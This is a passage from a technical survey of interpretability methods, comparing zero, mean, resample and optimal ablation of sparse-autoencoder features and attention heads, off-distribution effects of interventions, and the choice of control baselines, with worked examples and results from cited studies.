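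The two corruptions gave different results on the same network. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, the peak effect in the middle layers was two to five times higher with noise than with the other corruption. When GPT-2 small had to name the correct one of two people in a sentence, the two corruptions identified different sets of attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens.

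Zhang and Nanda also found a likely reason. The heads that copy the answer normally put 58% of their attention on the right name. After a word swap, they kept this pattern with the names' roles exchanged, but with noise they split their attention, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other. The noise apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information. They recommended swapping words where possible, though they didn't claim that the noise results were illusory.

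### A feature whose driver depends on the method

A spare-time experiment described in a forum post got conflicting answers from zero and mean ablation. It concerned a feature in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B that fires when a word repeats, and the aim was to find the attention head that drives it. The experimenter ablated the layer's heads one at a time on 2,000 artificial prompts with a repeated token, and recorded the change in the feature's strength:

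| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Zero-ablating head 3 clearly lowers the feature's strength the most. Mean ablation doesn't lower it for any of these heads, and the largest effect is an increase when head 2 is ablated.

The experimenter blamed zero ablation, since a head almost never outputs exactly zero in normal use. The choice of prompts could also explain the numbers, because the mean came from the same 2,000 prompts, all of which contained a repetition. If head 3 helps detect the repetition on every prompt, its average output retains at least part of that help, and mean ablation leaves that part in place, as with the constant feature of strength 4. Taking the mean over ordinary text would help to separate the two explanations. The experimenter tested only one layer and didn't try resampling,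 so the results show that the methods can conflict but not how often. For a second feature, ablating head 6 lowered the strength by about 30% with both methods.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that an ablation does damage by deleting information about the input, and can do more by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. For example, a replacement value might make the network treat the prompt as a different one, or it might conflict with the rest of the activation. Only the damage from deletion reflects how important the component is.

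Every replacement that ignores the input deletes the same information, so they choose the constant that gives the lowest expected loss. Resampling can't do better, because its expected loss is an average of the expected losses for different constants, and an average can't be lower than the minimum.

They tested this on all the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small, using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zero ablation. They also compared each method with counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for mean and resample, and 0.59 for zero.

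Counterfactual ablation isn't a ground truth, so this agreement is only suggestive. The gaps may also be smaller for SAE features, because a feature's strength is a single number, while a head's output is a vector with many numbers to tune.

The best constant also depends on the loss. For the rare feature with a linear readout, the best constant is the mean, 0.5, if the loss is the squared change in output. If the loss is the absolute change, the best constant is the median, 0, so optimal ablation is the same as zero ablation.

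Researchers have to search for the constant. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and runs up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent, stopping early when the loss on separate validation prompts no longer improves. For one feature, trying a grid of values would be enough. With either method, the final test needs prompts that were not used in the search, because the lowest loss on the search prompts tends to understate the damage on new ones.

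### Comparisons on SAE features

For SAE features, the choice of donor can matter more than the choice between zero and mean. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on each model from different random seeds and ranked the features by how much ablating each one raised the loss. They then checked what percentage of the top 50 had a close match in another SAE of the same model:

| Model | Zero | Mean | Resample, any value | Resample, only where the feature fires | Whole dictionary |
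|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 83.0 | 46.6 |
| Pythia-160M | 13.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 50.5 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 | 39.5 | 8.0 | 96.5 | 66.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0 | 86.5 | 73.0 | 90.0 | 58.1 |

The fifth column leaves zeros unchanged and replaces each positive strength with another positive strength of the same feature. For Llama and Gemma, the resampling columns rank only a preselected part of the dictionary. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 features under zero ablation have no match in another SAE, compared with 8 or 9 under the fires-only rule, so the two lists can share at most 11 features.

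Delisle and Tan trace this to massive activations, extremely large values in a few coordinates at certain tokens. In GPT-2, these values put 97% of the activation variance along one direction. An SAE can reconstruct this direction from many groups of features whose other components cancel out, and each training run finds a different group. Ablating one feature in the group leaves the others' components uncancelled, which does a lot of damage. In four models, removing only the part of each top feature's contribution that lies outside the dominant direction reproduced 88–100% of the average effect of ablating the whole feature.

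The fires-only rule probably ranks such features lower because swapping one positive value for a similar one barely disturbs the cancellation. In Gemma-2-2B, where the dominant direction holds 78% of the variance, all the methods select mostly reproducible features. A feature that exists in only one training run is a poor basis for a claim about the model, however large its ablation effect, though reproducibility doesn't show that a feature is relevant to any behaviour.

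### Choosing donors

The choice of donors determines which claim is tested. Drawing donors from any text tests whether the feature's value on this prompt matters compared with a typical value, while drawing them from places where the feature fires tests only whether its exact strength matters. For the rare feature that has the value 10 whenever it fires, the second rule replaces 10 with 10 and gives an effect of zero, even though the feature's presence contributes 10 units of output.

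Donors from matched prompts, which differ only in the information under study, give the most specific test. However, Li and Janson point out that someone has to design the prompt pairs for each behaviour, which may be impossible for general behaviours, and that the replacement still carries any information the two prompts share.

Donors can also be too similar to the original. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) reports that a transformer that writes mathematical formulas still produced the sine operator at a high rate when every component received a resampled value. No single component could have shown its full effect in that set-up. A researcher can check for this beforehand by replacing every component at once and confirming that the behaviour disappears.

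Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all the methods on one scale for pairs of contrasting prompts. If a unit has the value $a(x)$ on one prompt and $a(x')$ on the other, then setting it to $v$ gives the dose

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a(x') - a(x)}, \qquad m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the feature unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint of the two prompts' values, and −1 fully swaps in the other prompt's value. Suppose a feature has strength 10 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Zero ablation on the true statement gives a dose of −1.5, which overshoots the full swap. On the false statement it gives a dose of +1.5, which moves the feature further from its value on the true statement and strengthens the signal the researcher meant to remove. Ahmad and colleagues experimented on neurons and other directions taken from the weights,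 but the arithmetic is the same for SAE features.

The effect of a swap is weak evidence about the effect of zeroing. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified model that a swap's effect depends on the difference between the two prompts' values, while the effect of zeroing depends only on the original value. Neither effect bounds the other without further assumptions.

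### The extra variance from resampling

Zero and mean ablation give the same result every time on a given prompt, but resampling adds noise because the donor is drawn at random. For the rare feature with a linear readout, a single donor adds noise with a standard deviation of $10\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 2.2$. Averaging over 16 donors, the number that Delisle and Tan used, reduces this to about 0.54. Averaging over more prompts reduces the noise further if each prompt gets fresh donors, but the noise stays at 0.54 if all prompts share the same 16.

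Sixteen donors are also too few to represent a rare feature. If the feature fires on 5% of inputs, there is a 44% chance that it is zero on all 16 donors, and if it fires on 0.1%, the chance is 98%. Resampling a rare feature is therefore mostly zero ablation, with an occasional large injection of the feature. A more efficient design runs the zero case once, uses the remaining runs on positive donors, and weights the two parts by how often the feature is inactive and active.

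### Whether a claim should hold under several ablation types

Some conclusions don't depend on the ablation method. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used zero ablation to test whether groups of components are specific to one task, and reached the same conclusions with mean ablation. Other results vary a lot with the method. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks GPT-2's attention heads by their individual ablation effects to find heads that take over when others fail. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scores 0.60 with zero ablation, 0.69 with resampling and 0.75 with mean ablation.

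Many researchers treat zero ablation as the crudest option for attention heads. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), for example, calls it harsher than mean ablation and uses it only as a robustness check. Zero ablation is much easier to justify for sparse features. A feature that fires on 1% of tokens has an activation of zero on the other 99%, so zero is its most common value, whereas its mean may be a value it never takes. Zero ablation also needs no reference set and doesn't affect prompts where the feature is inactive, which makes it a sensible default for rare features.

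Mean ablation is better for features that are nearly always on, because zero would be an unusual value for them and the question is usually whether their variation matters. Resampling uses only values that the feature takes on other inputs, and is the natural choice when the claim contrasts two kinds of prompt. However, a resampled value can still be abnormal in combination with the rest of the prompt.

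Optimal ablation gives the most cautious estimate of an ablation's effect. For an edit at a single token, if the best constant replacement raises the loss by more than the smallest meaningful amount, then zero, mean and ordinary resample ablation must do so too. Optimal ablation alone can therefore test a claim that is meant to hold for any replacement, provided the search has come close to the true minimum. The guarantee applies to the loss against the model's normal output, not to the drop in one token's logit.

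A good rule is to choose the ablation method that matches the claim before seeing the results, and to report a second method as a check. If zero ablation has a large effect and mean ablation has almost none, for example, the feature may be contributing a constant. Requiring every feature to pass under every method would generally be too strict. A constant feature carries no information about the prompt, so it fails under mean ablation even if the output depends on it.

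The rule for combining methods also affects the error rate. A researcher who tests a feature with three methods at 0.05 each, and reports it if any test is significant, can have a false positive rate of up to 15%. Requiring all three to be significant keeps the rate at 5% or less, without any correction, for the claim that the feature has an effect under every method. This requirement reduces power. If each test detects a real effect 80% of the time, all three will detect it together between 40% and 80% of the time, depending on how closely their results agree.

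## Ablations that push the network outside its normal range

A feature can pass under several ablation methods and still owe its effect to a state that the network never enters by itself. Researchers call an activation off-distribution when ordinary inputs don't produce it, and the objection to ablations that create such activations goes like this:

1. The researcher measures the effect after editing an activation.
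2. Ordinary inputs never produce the edited activation.
3. Training adjusted the network's responses only to activations that ordinary inputs produce.
4. So the effect may show how the network reacts to an abnormal state, and not what the feature normally does.

Nobody disputes premise 1. Premise 2, taken literally, is true of almost every edit, including those too small to matter. A finite set of inputs produces a finite set of activation vectors, and an edited vector will almost never match one of them exactly. The premise therefore needs a stronger reading, in which the edited activation differs from natural ones in a way that later layers respond to.

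Because of premise 3, Li and Janson expect conflicting replacement values to make later activations incoherent. But networks often handle new inputs well, so a network doesn't necessarily respond strangely to a state it wasn't trained on, which is why the conclusion is worded with "may". The argument is a reason to check a result, but it doesn't refute the result.

### Two features that always equal 1

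Suppose two features, $a$ and $b$, equal 1 on every input, and the output is $\max(0, a - b)$, which is therefore always 0. Setting $b$ to zero raises the output to 1, but replacing $b$ with its mean or its value on another real input leaves it at 1, so the output doesn't change. None of the three methods detects $a$, since even setting $a$ to zero gives $\max(0, -1) = 0$.

There is a good case that $b$ is causally relevant even though it is constant. The network subtracts $b$ just before the output, and without that subtraction the output would be 1.

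The argument for no is that $b$, like the constant feature of strength 4 in the linear example, carries no information about the input. The effect of zeroing it also depends on what the function does at $a = 1$, $b = 0$, a combination that no input produces. A network that computed $b \cdot \max(0, a - b)$ would have the same features and the same output on every real input, but zeroing $b$ would have no effect.

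Both answers are correct because they concern different claims. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a paper on attention heads in reasoning models, treats a large effect from zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs a head under complete removal.

A small change to the example causes problems for the other methods too. Let $a$ and $b$ still be equal, but with both 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the other half. The output is still always 0. Resampling $b$ pairs $b = 0$ with $a = 1$ a quarter of the time, which raises the average output to 0.25. Mean ablation also gives 0.25, and zero ablation gives 0.5, so all three methods produce an effect. Under zero ablation and resampling, each feature still takes a value it normally takes, and only the combination is new.

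### The same pattern in language models

Massive activations in real networks closely resemble the constant feature. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest one averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, so zero is about 18 standard deviations below its mean. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that setting four of these values to zero reduced average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their means left it at 68.94%.

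As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed the same number of activations of roughly median size, which did no harm. But the median magnitude is only about 0.2, so these edits were much smaller than zeroing the massive activations. The control therefore can't separate the importance of the massive activations from the size of the disturbance.

Other models react very differently. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on a wider range of models and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss:

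| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,976.89 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

They found no clear way to predict which models would break. So an extreme edit is a warning sign, but it doesn't always cause an extreme response.

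### How an edit can cause an abnormal response

Ablating a feature can push the network outside its normal range by changing the activation's length, or norm. Normalisation layers divide an activation by its overall size. Suppose an activation has length 100, and a feature contributes 10 units at right angles to everything else. Removing the feature shortens the activation to 99.5, so normalisation enlarges everything else by 0.5%. If the feature contributes 80 units, the remaining length is 60 and everything else grows by 67%. Later layers then receive a changed signal about features the researcher did not ablate.

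This rescaling effect should be small for most features. When Ahmad and colleagues edited one or two neurons, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the changes they audited in later neurons' contributions.

Edits can also break correlations. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give the example of natural activations that fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Patching the second coordinate of the natural point $(0, r)$ into the natural point $(r, 0)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because its distance from the origin is $r\sqrt{2}$. They prove that enough patches of this kind will produce a point outside any shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

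Resampling a feature takes its strength from one input and the rest of the activation from another, so it can create combinations that text rarely produces. Zero ablation can do this too. A "plural noun" feature is usually inactive, and a feature for the word "keys" is sometimes active, but the "keys" feature is rarely active when the plural one is not. Zeroing the plural feature on the word "keys" creates that combination.

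An abnormal combination can then switch on a dormant pathway, a part of the network that ordinary inputs leave inactive. In another of Grant and colleagues' examples, three units take a four-number activation as input, and a positive total output means "class A". The third unit computes $\max(0, h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$, which is 0 for every natural activation. Adding the average difference between the classes to the class-B activation $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. The third unit rises to 0.5 while the others stay at 0, so this normally inactive unit alone flips the decision to class A.

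Moving the edited activation to the nearest mixture of natural class-A activations removes this effect, which Grant and colleagues take as confirmation that the abnormality caused it. However, that mixture is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, the average of the two class-A activations, and it also scores 0. Even a mean of natural activations can be abnormal for the network.

### The subspace-patching illusion

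The dispute over dormant pathways began with Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They built a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. Its three hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no connection to the output, and the second is always 0, so only the third contributes to the output.

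Suppose the input is 1 and we patch in the value from an input of 5, but only along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden units change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This is exactly the output for an input of 5, even though the third unit, which normally carries the signal, hasn't changed. The patch works because the difference in the disconnected first unit activates the dormant second unit.

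Makelov and colleagues reported the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on sentences that the model must complete with the correct one of two names. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that swapping its value between prompts changes the answer. In one feed-forward layer, patching the trained direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer didn't reduce it. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream, the reduction was 140.7% before that part was removed and 127.5% after.

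In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". The trained direction in the feed-forward layer flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they interpreted as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of about half is still meaningful, because several components often share a signal.

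Wu and colleagues also applied the removal step to the toy network, where the genuine third unit kept only 20% of its effect. By the same calculation, the supposedly illusory direction keeps 40%, so the test ranks the two in the wrong order. If the remaining part is rescaled to length one, as Makelov and colleagues did in their experiments, both directions keep 100%. The toy network is a poor test of the method because its output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer.

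An SAE feature is less likely to have this problem than a DAS direction, because SAE training doesn't search for large effects on the output. But a researcher who ablates 16,384 features and keeps those with the largest effects is doing such a search.

### How often interventions go wrong

Interventions often push activations outside their natural distribution. Grant and colleagues found this when they used DAS, added average differences between classes, or replaced activations with SAE reconstructions. In the SAE case, they replaced the whole activation, which is a bigger change than removing one feature and keeping the error term.

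Much of this divergence may be harmless. If later layers don't use a direction, moving activations along it can't affect the output. Grant and colleagues stress that whether the divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made, since an edit that doesn't change the final answer can still change the intermediate steps. An edit can also be harmless in one context and change the answer in another.

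Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted dormant pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters to find out which successful interventions are misleading. The pathways do nothing on the test prompts, and switching them off shows which interventions relied on them. When DAS was trained on a model with an easily visible pathway, 81–100% of its successes on a pronoun task relied mainly on that pathway.

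In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions depended on later neurons going outside their usual ranges. The exception was in Qwen2.5-7B, where 49 of 154 successes on subject–verb agreement depended on this when DAS couldn't use the main direction of variation.

These low rates are only partly reassuring. The same check caught 80–94% of the planted cases in which individual neurons left their ranges, but at most 2.6% of those in which only the combination of activations was abnormal. Liu and Chen also didn't ablate SAE features, so their rates are indirect evidence about feature studies.

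### Diagnostics

In partial ablation, a researcher reduces a feature's strength in steps, for example to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of its natural activation, and plots the effect. A roughly straight line suggests that full removal extends a response already present near the natural activation. A flat stretch followed by a jump suggests that larger reductions trigger a new response.

Ahmad and colleagues found that the response changed almost linearly as they moved neurons between their values on true and false statements. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the responses at two others with a median error of 9% of the response range. Beyond a full swap the response levelled off, so results from larger edits can't be scaled down to estimate the effect of smaller ones.

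Guo and colleagues found that gradients usually predict the sign of a feature ablation's effect, which also suggests that fully removing a feature rarely reverses the local trend. But a linear response doesn't prove that the network stayed within its normal range. In the example where both features always equal 1, lowering $b$ from 1 to 0 raises the output linearly, even though every value below 1 is outside the normal range.

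**Distance from natural activations.** The Mahalanobis distance takes correlations into account:

$$D(a') = \sqrt{(a' - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a' - \mu)}$$

Here $a'$ is the edited activation, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of natural activations. If two features each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.99, the points $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are equally far from the mean in Euclidean distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.0 and 14.1.

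A large distance from normal activations shows that an edit is unusual, but not that the abnormality caused the effect. Liu and Chen measured how well this distance separates edits that succeed through a planted pathway from those that succeed genuinely. Scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural activation did worse than chance in every model, probably because a planted pathway allows a small, ordinary-looking edit to change the model's decision.

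Looking further downstream worked better. Liu and Chen forced later neurons back into the ranges they have in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The score was 0.82–1.00 when individual neurons left their ranges, and 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models when only the combination was abnormal.

A sham perturbation is an edit of the same length as the ablation, made at the same tokens but in an unrelated direction. If the sham does as much damage as the ablation, the disturbance alone could explain the result. In a related comparison in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), mean-ablating the 1% of units most responsive to grammar lowered performance by 7.88% on average, and ablating an equal number of random units lowered it by 5.82%.

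Two edits of equal length can disturb the output by different amounts, because the output is more sensitive to some directions than others. For a small edit $\delta$, *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* predicts the change in the next-token distribution as $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top G\,\delta$, where $G$ measures this sensitivity. Across 99 small edits, the median ratio of measured to predicted change was 1.000. A fairer comparison uses shams with the same predicted change as the ablation, to test whether the ablation shifts the target logit more than an equally disruptive edit does.

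If zero ablation has a large effect and resampling has none, the effect may come from setting the activation to an abnormal value. Agreement between two ablation types is evidence against this only if their replacement values differ. *Different types of syntactic agreement* reports correlations of 0.988–0.999 between the effects of zero and mean ablation in five model families, but average activations in those models were close to zero, so both methods used nearly the same replacement values. In GPT-2, where many averages are far from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

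Ablation methods can also agree on ranking but give different effect sizes. *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the same group of components in GPT-2 ranked first under swapping, zeroing and mean ablation, but the size of the measured contrast depended on the method. The same contrast could therefore pass a minimum-effect test under one method and fail it under another.

### Why more data doesn't remove the error

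Suppose a researcher wants to know a feature's normal contribution, $\theta$, but the abnormal state adds an average change of $\beta$. With $n$ independent prompts, the measured average is

$$\bar d = \theta + \beta + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{standard deviation of the noise} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Using more prompts reduces the noise but does not change $\beta$. Suppose $\theta = 0$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.3$. A strict correction for 16,384 tests divides the 0.05 cutoff by the number of tests, so the average must be about 4.5 standard errors above zero to be significant. The expected average reaches this threshold with 184 prompts. With 1,000 prompts it is 10.5 standard errors above zero, so the feature tests as significant almost every time even though its normal contribution is zero.

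As with the feature for cryptographic keys, the correction works, but the interpretation is wrong because the change in output isn't the feature's normal contribution. Controlling the false discovery rate has the same limitation, and ranking features by effect size can make the problem worse by moving features with a large $\beta$ to the top. Comparing each feature with a control removes only the part of $\beta$ that the feature and its control share.

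A different edit might reduce $\beta$, for example one that takes donors from prompts where the rest of the activation is similar. Otherwise, the researcher can narrow the claim to the effect of complete removal, which includes $\beta$.

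## Random directions, matched features and randomised networks as baselines

What a comparison with a control shows depends on how closely the control resembles the feature. A crude control is easy to beat, because it differs from the feature in many ways at once. A good control differs only in the property that the claim is about. Choosing a control therefore also means choosing a null hypothesis:

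| Control | What it shares with the feature | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random direction, projected out | The number of dimensions | Any direction matters as much |
| Covariance-matched direction, projected out | The directions in which activations tend to vary | Any direction with typical variation matters as much |
| Size-matched direction | The edited tokens and the length of each edit | Any equally large edit does as much damage |
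| Shuffled feature | The numbers in the feature's direction, in a different order | The order of the numbers doesn't matter |
| Real feature, matched on firing rate and strength | Activity, and an origin in the same SAE | Any equally active feature matters as much |
| Edit with the same predicted disturbance | The expected change in the whole output | Any equally disruptive edit affects the target as much |

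### Why uniformly random directions are weak

Suppose a researcher draws a direction $u$ uniformly from all unit vectors in $d$ dimensions and projects it out of an activation $a$. The average squared length removed is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(u^\top a)^2\right] = \frac{\|a\|^2}{d}$$

because the squared components of $a$ along $d$ perpendicular axes add up to $\|a\|^2$, and a uniform draw favours no axis. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, this is 0.04% of the squared length.

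If the activation has length 100, a typical edit of this kind is about 2 units long. Ablating a feature that contributes 10 units makes an edit almost five times as long. For small edits, the change in the next-token distribution grows with the square of the length, so ablating the feature would cause 23 times as much change even if the network were no more sensitive to its direction than to any other. A test against uniformly random directions is therefore not much stricter than a test for a nonzero effect.

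Real activations also vary far more along some directions than others, and a uniform draw mostly misses the high-variance ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes a better method, which estimates the covariance of the activations from 100,000 tokens, samples a vector from a normal distribution with that covariance, and rescales it to length one. Suppose 24 of the 2,304 directions hold half the variance in equal shares, and the rest share the other half. A covariance-matched direction then captures about 1% of the variance on average, 24 times as much as a uniform one.

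Such a direction still has a component on nearly every token, whereas a sparse feature may fire on 1% of them. The sham perturbation described earlier is a size-matched control that fixes this by making the edit $a - f_i(x)\,u$. It still differs from ablation in how it changes the activation's length. Removing a large feature usually shortens the activation, so normalisation layers enlarge everything else, but subtracting an unrelated direction usually lengthens it, so they shrink everything else. In the earlier example of a feature that contributes 80 units to an activation of length 100, the new lengths are 60 and about 128.

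A shuffled control can also be too weak. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* measures how far pairs of models share the directions along which their word probabilities are most sensitive. The overlap is 0.698, and shuffling the words reduces it to 0.025, which makes almost all of the overlap look like real sharing. A stricter null, which keeps the size of each word's change and randomises only the direction, gives an overlap of 0.636, so only about 9% of the original figure remains to be explained. Permuting the coordinates of a feature's direction can cause the same problem, since this also moves any unusually large values to coordinates where they don't normally occur.

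Using another real feature from the same SAE as the control avoids several of these problems. Its direction comes from real activations, and zeroing it puts the network in roughly the same kind of state as zeroing the tested feature, so the comparison should also cancel part of any off-distribution effect. However, some controls may also affect the behaviour, which makes the test conservative, so a relevant feature can fail because its controls are relevant too.

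### Matching on strength or on sensitivity

Firing rate and strength don't describe how strongly the output responds to a direction. The same paper measured how much this omission matters, using 303 zero ablations of SAE features in Pythia-410M to compare the actual change in the next-token distribution with two quantities available before the ablation. The size of the feature's activation had a rank correlation of 0.896 with the actual change. The sensitivity formula $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top G\,\delta$, which accounts for both the size and direction of the edit, had a rank correlation of 0.997. The 95% interval for the difference between the two correlations was 0.069 to 0.136.

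Suppose two features each contribute 10 units, and the output's sensitivity per squared unit is 0.002 along one direction and 0.0005 along the other. The formula predicts divergences of 0.1 and 0.025. Matching on strength treats these features as equivalent, although ablating one disturbs the output four times as much as ablating the other.

Whether researchers should match controls on sensitivity depends on the claim. If the claim is that a feature matters for the output in general, matching on firing rate and strength makes more sense, because sensitivity is part of what makes the feature matter. A control with the same predicted divergence would almost always have nearly the same actual divergence, so the test could detect very little.

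If the claim is about one output, such as the logit of "are", matching on sensitivity is the better choice, because it tests whether the damage falls on that logit in particular. The 303 ablations support this distinction. Gradient estimates ranked the features' raw effects on a chosen token with a correlation of 0.987, but ranked the share of the probability change that fell on that token with a correlation of just 0.506. Dividing the squared gradient effect by the predicted disturbance gave 0.935 for the share and 0.525 for the raw effect.

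These results come from one SAE at one layer. The sensitivity formula is an approximation for small edits, so the correlation could be lower for features that make up a large part of the activation.

### Enriched features against matched controls

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* uses real matched features on a larger scale. The researchers trained SAEs at two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, with 6,144 or 8,192 features per SAE. They defined a feature's concept as the next token most over-represented where the feature fires, and the feature's enrichment as that token's frequency there divided by its frequency in the text overall. Between 605 and 1,453 features per SAE had an enrichment above 4. The researchers ablated the 150 most enriched features from each SAE, 600 in total, on separate text.

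They could evaluate 405 of the 600 features. For 191 of the others, the concept was too rare in the test text, and the remaining four had no suitable control. For 118 of those 191, the concept was the "send" in "Townsend", which occurs 140 times in a single article and never in the test text.

Each feature had three controls from the same SAE, with a similar firing rate and mean strength but a different concept. A feature counted as supported if ablating it raised the loss on its concept and passed the paper's specificity test, which had a cutoff of 1.96. The same test was applied to the controls, using the original feature's concept.

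The researchers also needed to know whether the test could detect a real effect. As a positive control, they ablated the gradient direction of the concept token's logit, which should by construction influence that token. The results were:

| Model and layer | Features evaluated | Features supported | Matched controls supported | Positive controls detected | Positive controls with the wrong sign |
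|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 93 | 24% | 0% | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 111 | 54% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 99 | 42% | 2% | 7% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 102 | 58% | 0% | 55% | 19% |
| All | 405 | 45% | 0.5% | | |

The difference between enriched features and controls is 45 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 29 to 58. The 0.5% for controls makes the gap look slightly larger than it is, because it combines each feature's three controls by majority vote. Using only the first control gives 2%, close to the 2.5% of scores that would exceed 1.96 by chance. Equally active features therefore had essentially no detectable effect on the concept, so activity alone can't explain the 45%.

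It is less clear what to conclude about the other 55%. In the Pythia-410M configurations, the positive control often had the wrong sign: ablating the gradient direction damaged the concept less than it damaged other predictions. The fault is probably in the control rather than the test, since the test supported 42% of the features in the configuration where the control did worst. Removing a direction lowers a logit only if the activation has a positive component along that direction, and using the gradient direction doesn't guarantee this.

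The positive controls therefore validated the test only in the two Pythia-160M configurations, where it detected 90% of them. In those configurations, the test supported 40% of the enriched features and none of the matched controls. If it missed one real effect in ten, the true share would be about 44%. But a gradient direction is unusually effective at moving its logit, so the test probably misses more of the weaker effects that SAE features have. The 90% figure is also somewhat circular, because the researchers used the same score to decide which configurations were valid and to count detections.

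Another test, which switched each feature on where it was inactive, supported 65% of the 405 features, including 100 of the 222 that ablation didn't support. At least one of the two tests supported 70%. These higher figures are harder to interpret because the switching-on test had no matched controls.

### Sixteen nulls that were too easy

The same study checked the enrichment criterion against four artificial nulls for each SAE: a random direction, the most enriched feature's direction with its coordinates permuted, the same direction with added noise, and the feature that fired least often. All 16 failed the criterion, since none had an enrichment above 1.2.

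That sounds reassuring, but the paper itself concludes that the suite "tests little". The three artificial directions count as firing wherever the activation has a positive component along them, which can easily be half of all tokens. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{P(\text{fires} \mid \text{token})}{P(\text{fires})} \le \frac{1}{P(\text{fires})}$$

so a direction that fires on half of the tokens can't have an enrichment above 2, whatever it represents. It would fail the cutoff of 4 automatically. The noisy direction shows the problem well. Its cosine similarity with the original feature is still about 0.86, yet its enrichment is at most 1.2, while the original's is between 137 and 187. A likely reason is that the artificial version lacks the SAE's threshold for firing. A fairer null would fire as rarely as a real feature.

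The matched-control result has a different weakness because the researchers changed the analysis after seeing a first result. Before the first run, they had fixed the main comparison and a rule for withdrawing the claim. That run supported 46% of features and 7% of controls. They then separated the text used for choosing concepts from the text used for testing, redefined the concept as the next token, subtracted only the feature's contribution instead of its whole direction, and added more controls. Most of these changes are improvements, and the gap between features and controls was large both before and after them (39 and 45 points). It would still be better to repeat the final analysis unchanged on new models.

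### Randomised networks

The controls so far all use a trained network, but the whole analysis can also be run on a network that can't contain the mechanism under study. The simplest example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses BERT, an early Google language model, with completely random weights. The paper passes 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and correlates the main directions of variation in each layer with whether the review is positive. Some correlations have p-values below 0.05, and a linear probe predicts sentiment better than chance.

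Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove the correlations. The probe is a harder case, because its accuracy is real but did not come from training the network. A random network still passes on information about which words are in the review.

The paper proposes a Monte Carlo test. The researcher computes a statistic $T_{\text{obs}}$ on the trained network, such as the accuracy of a probe, and repeats the whole analysis on $B$ randomised versions. The p-value is

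$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

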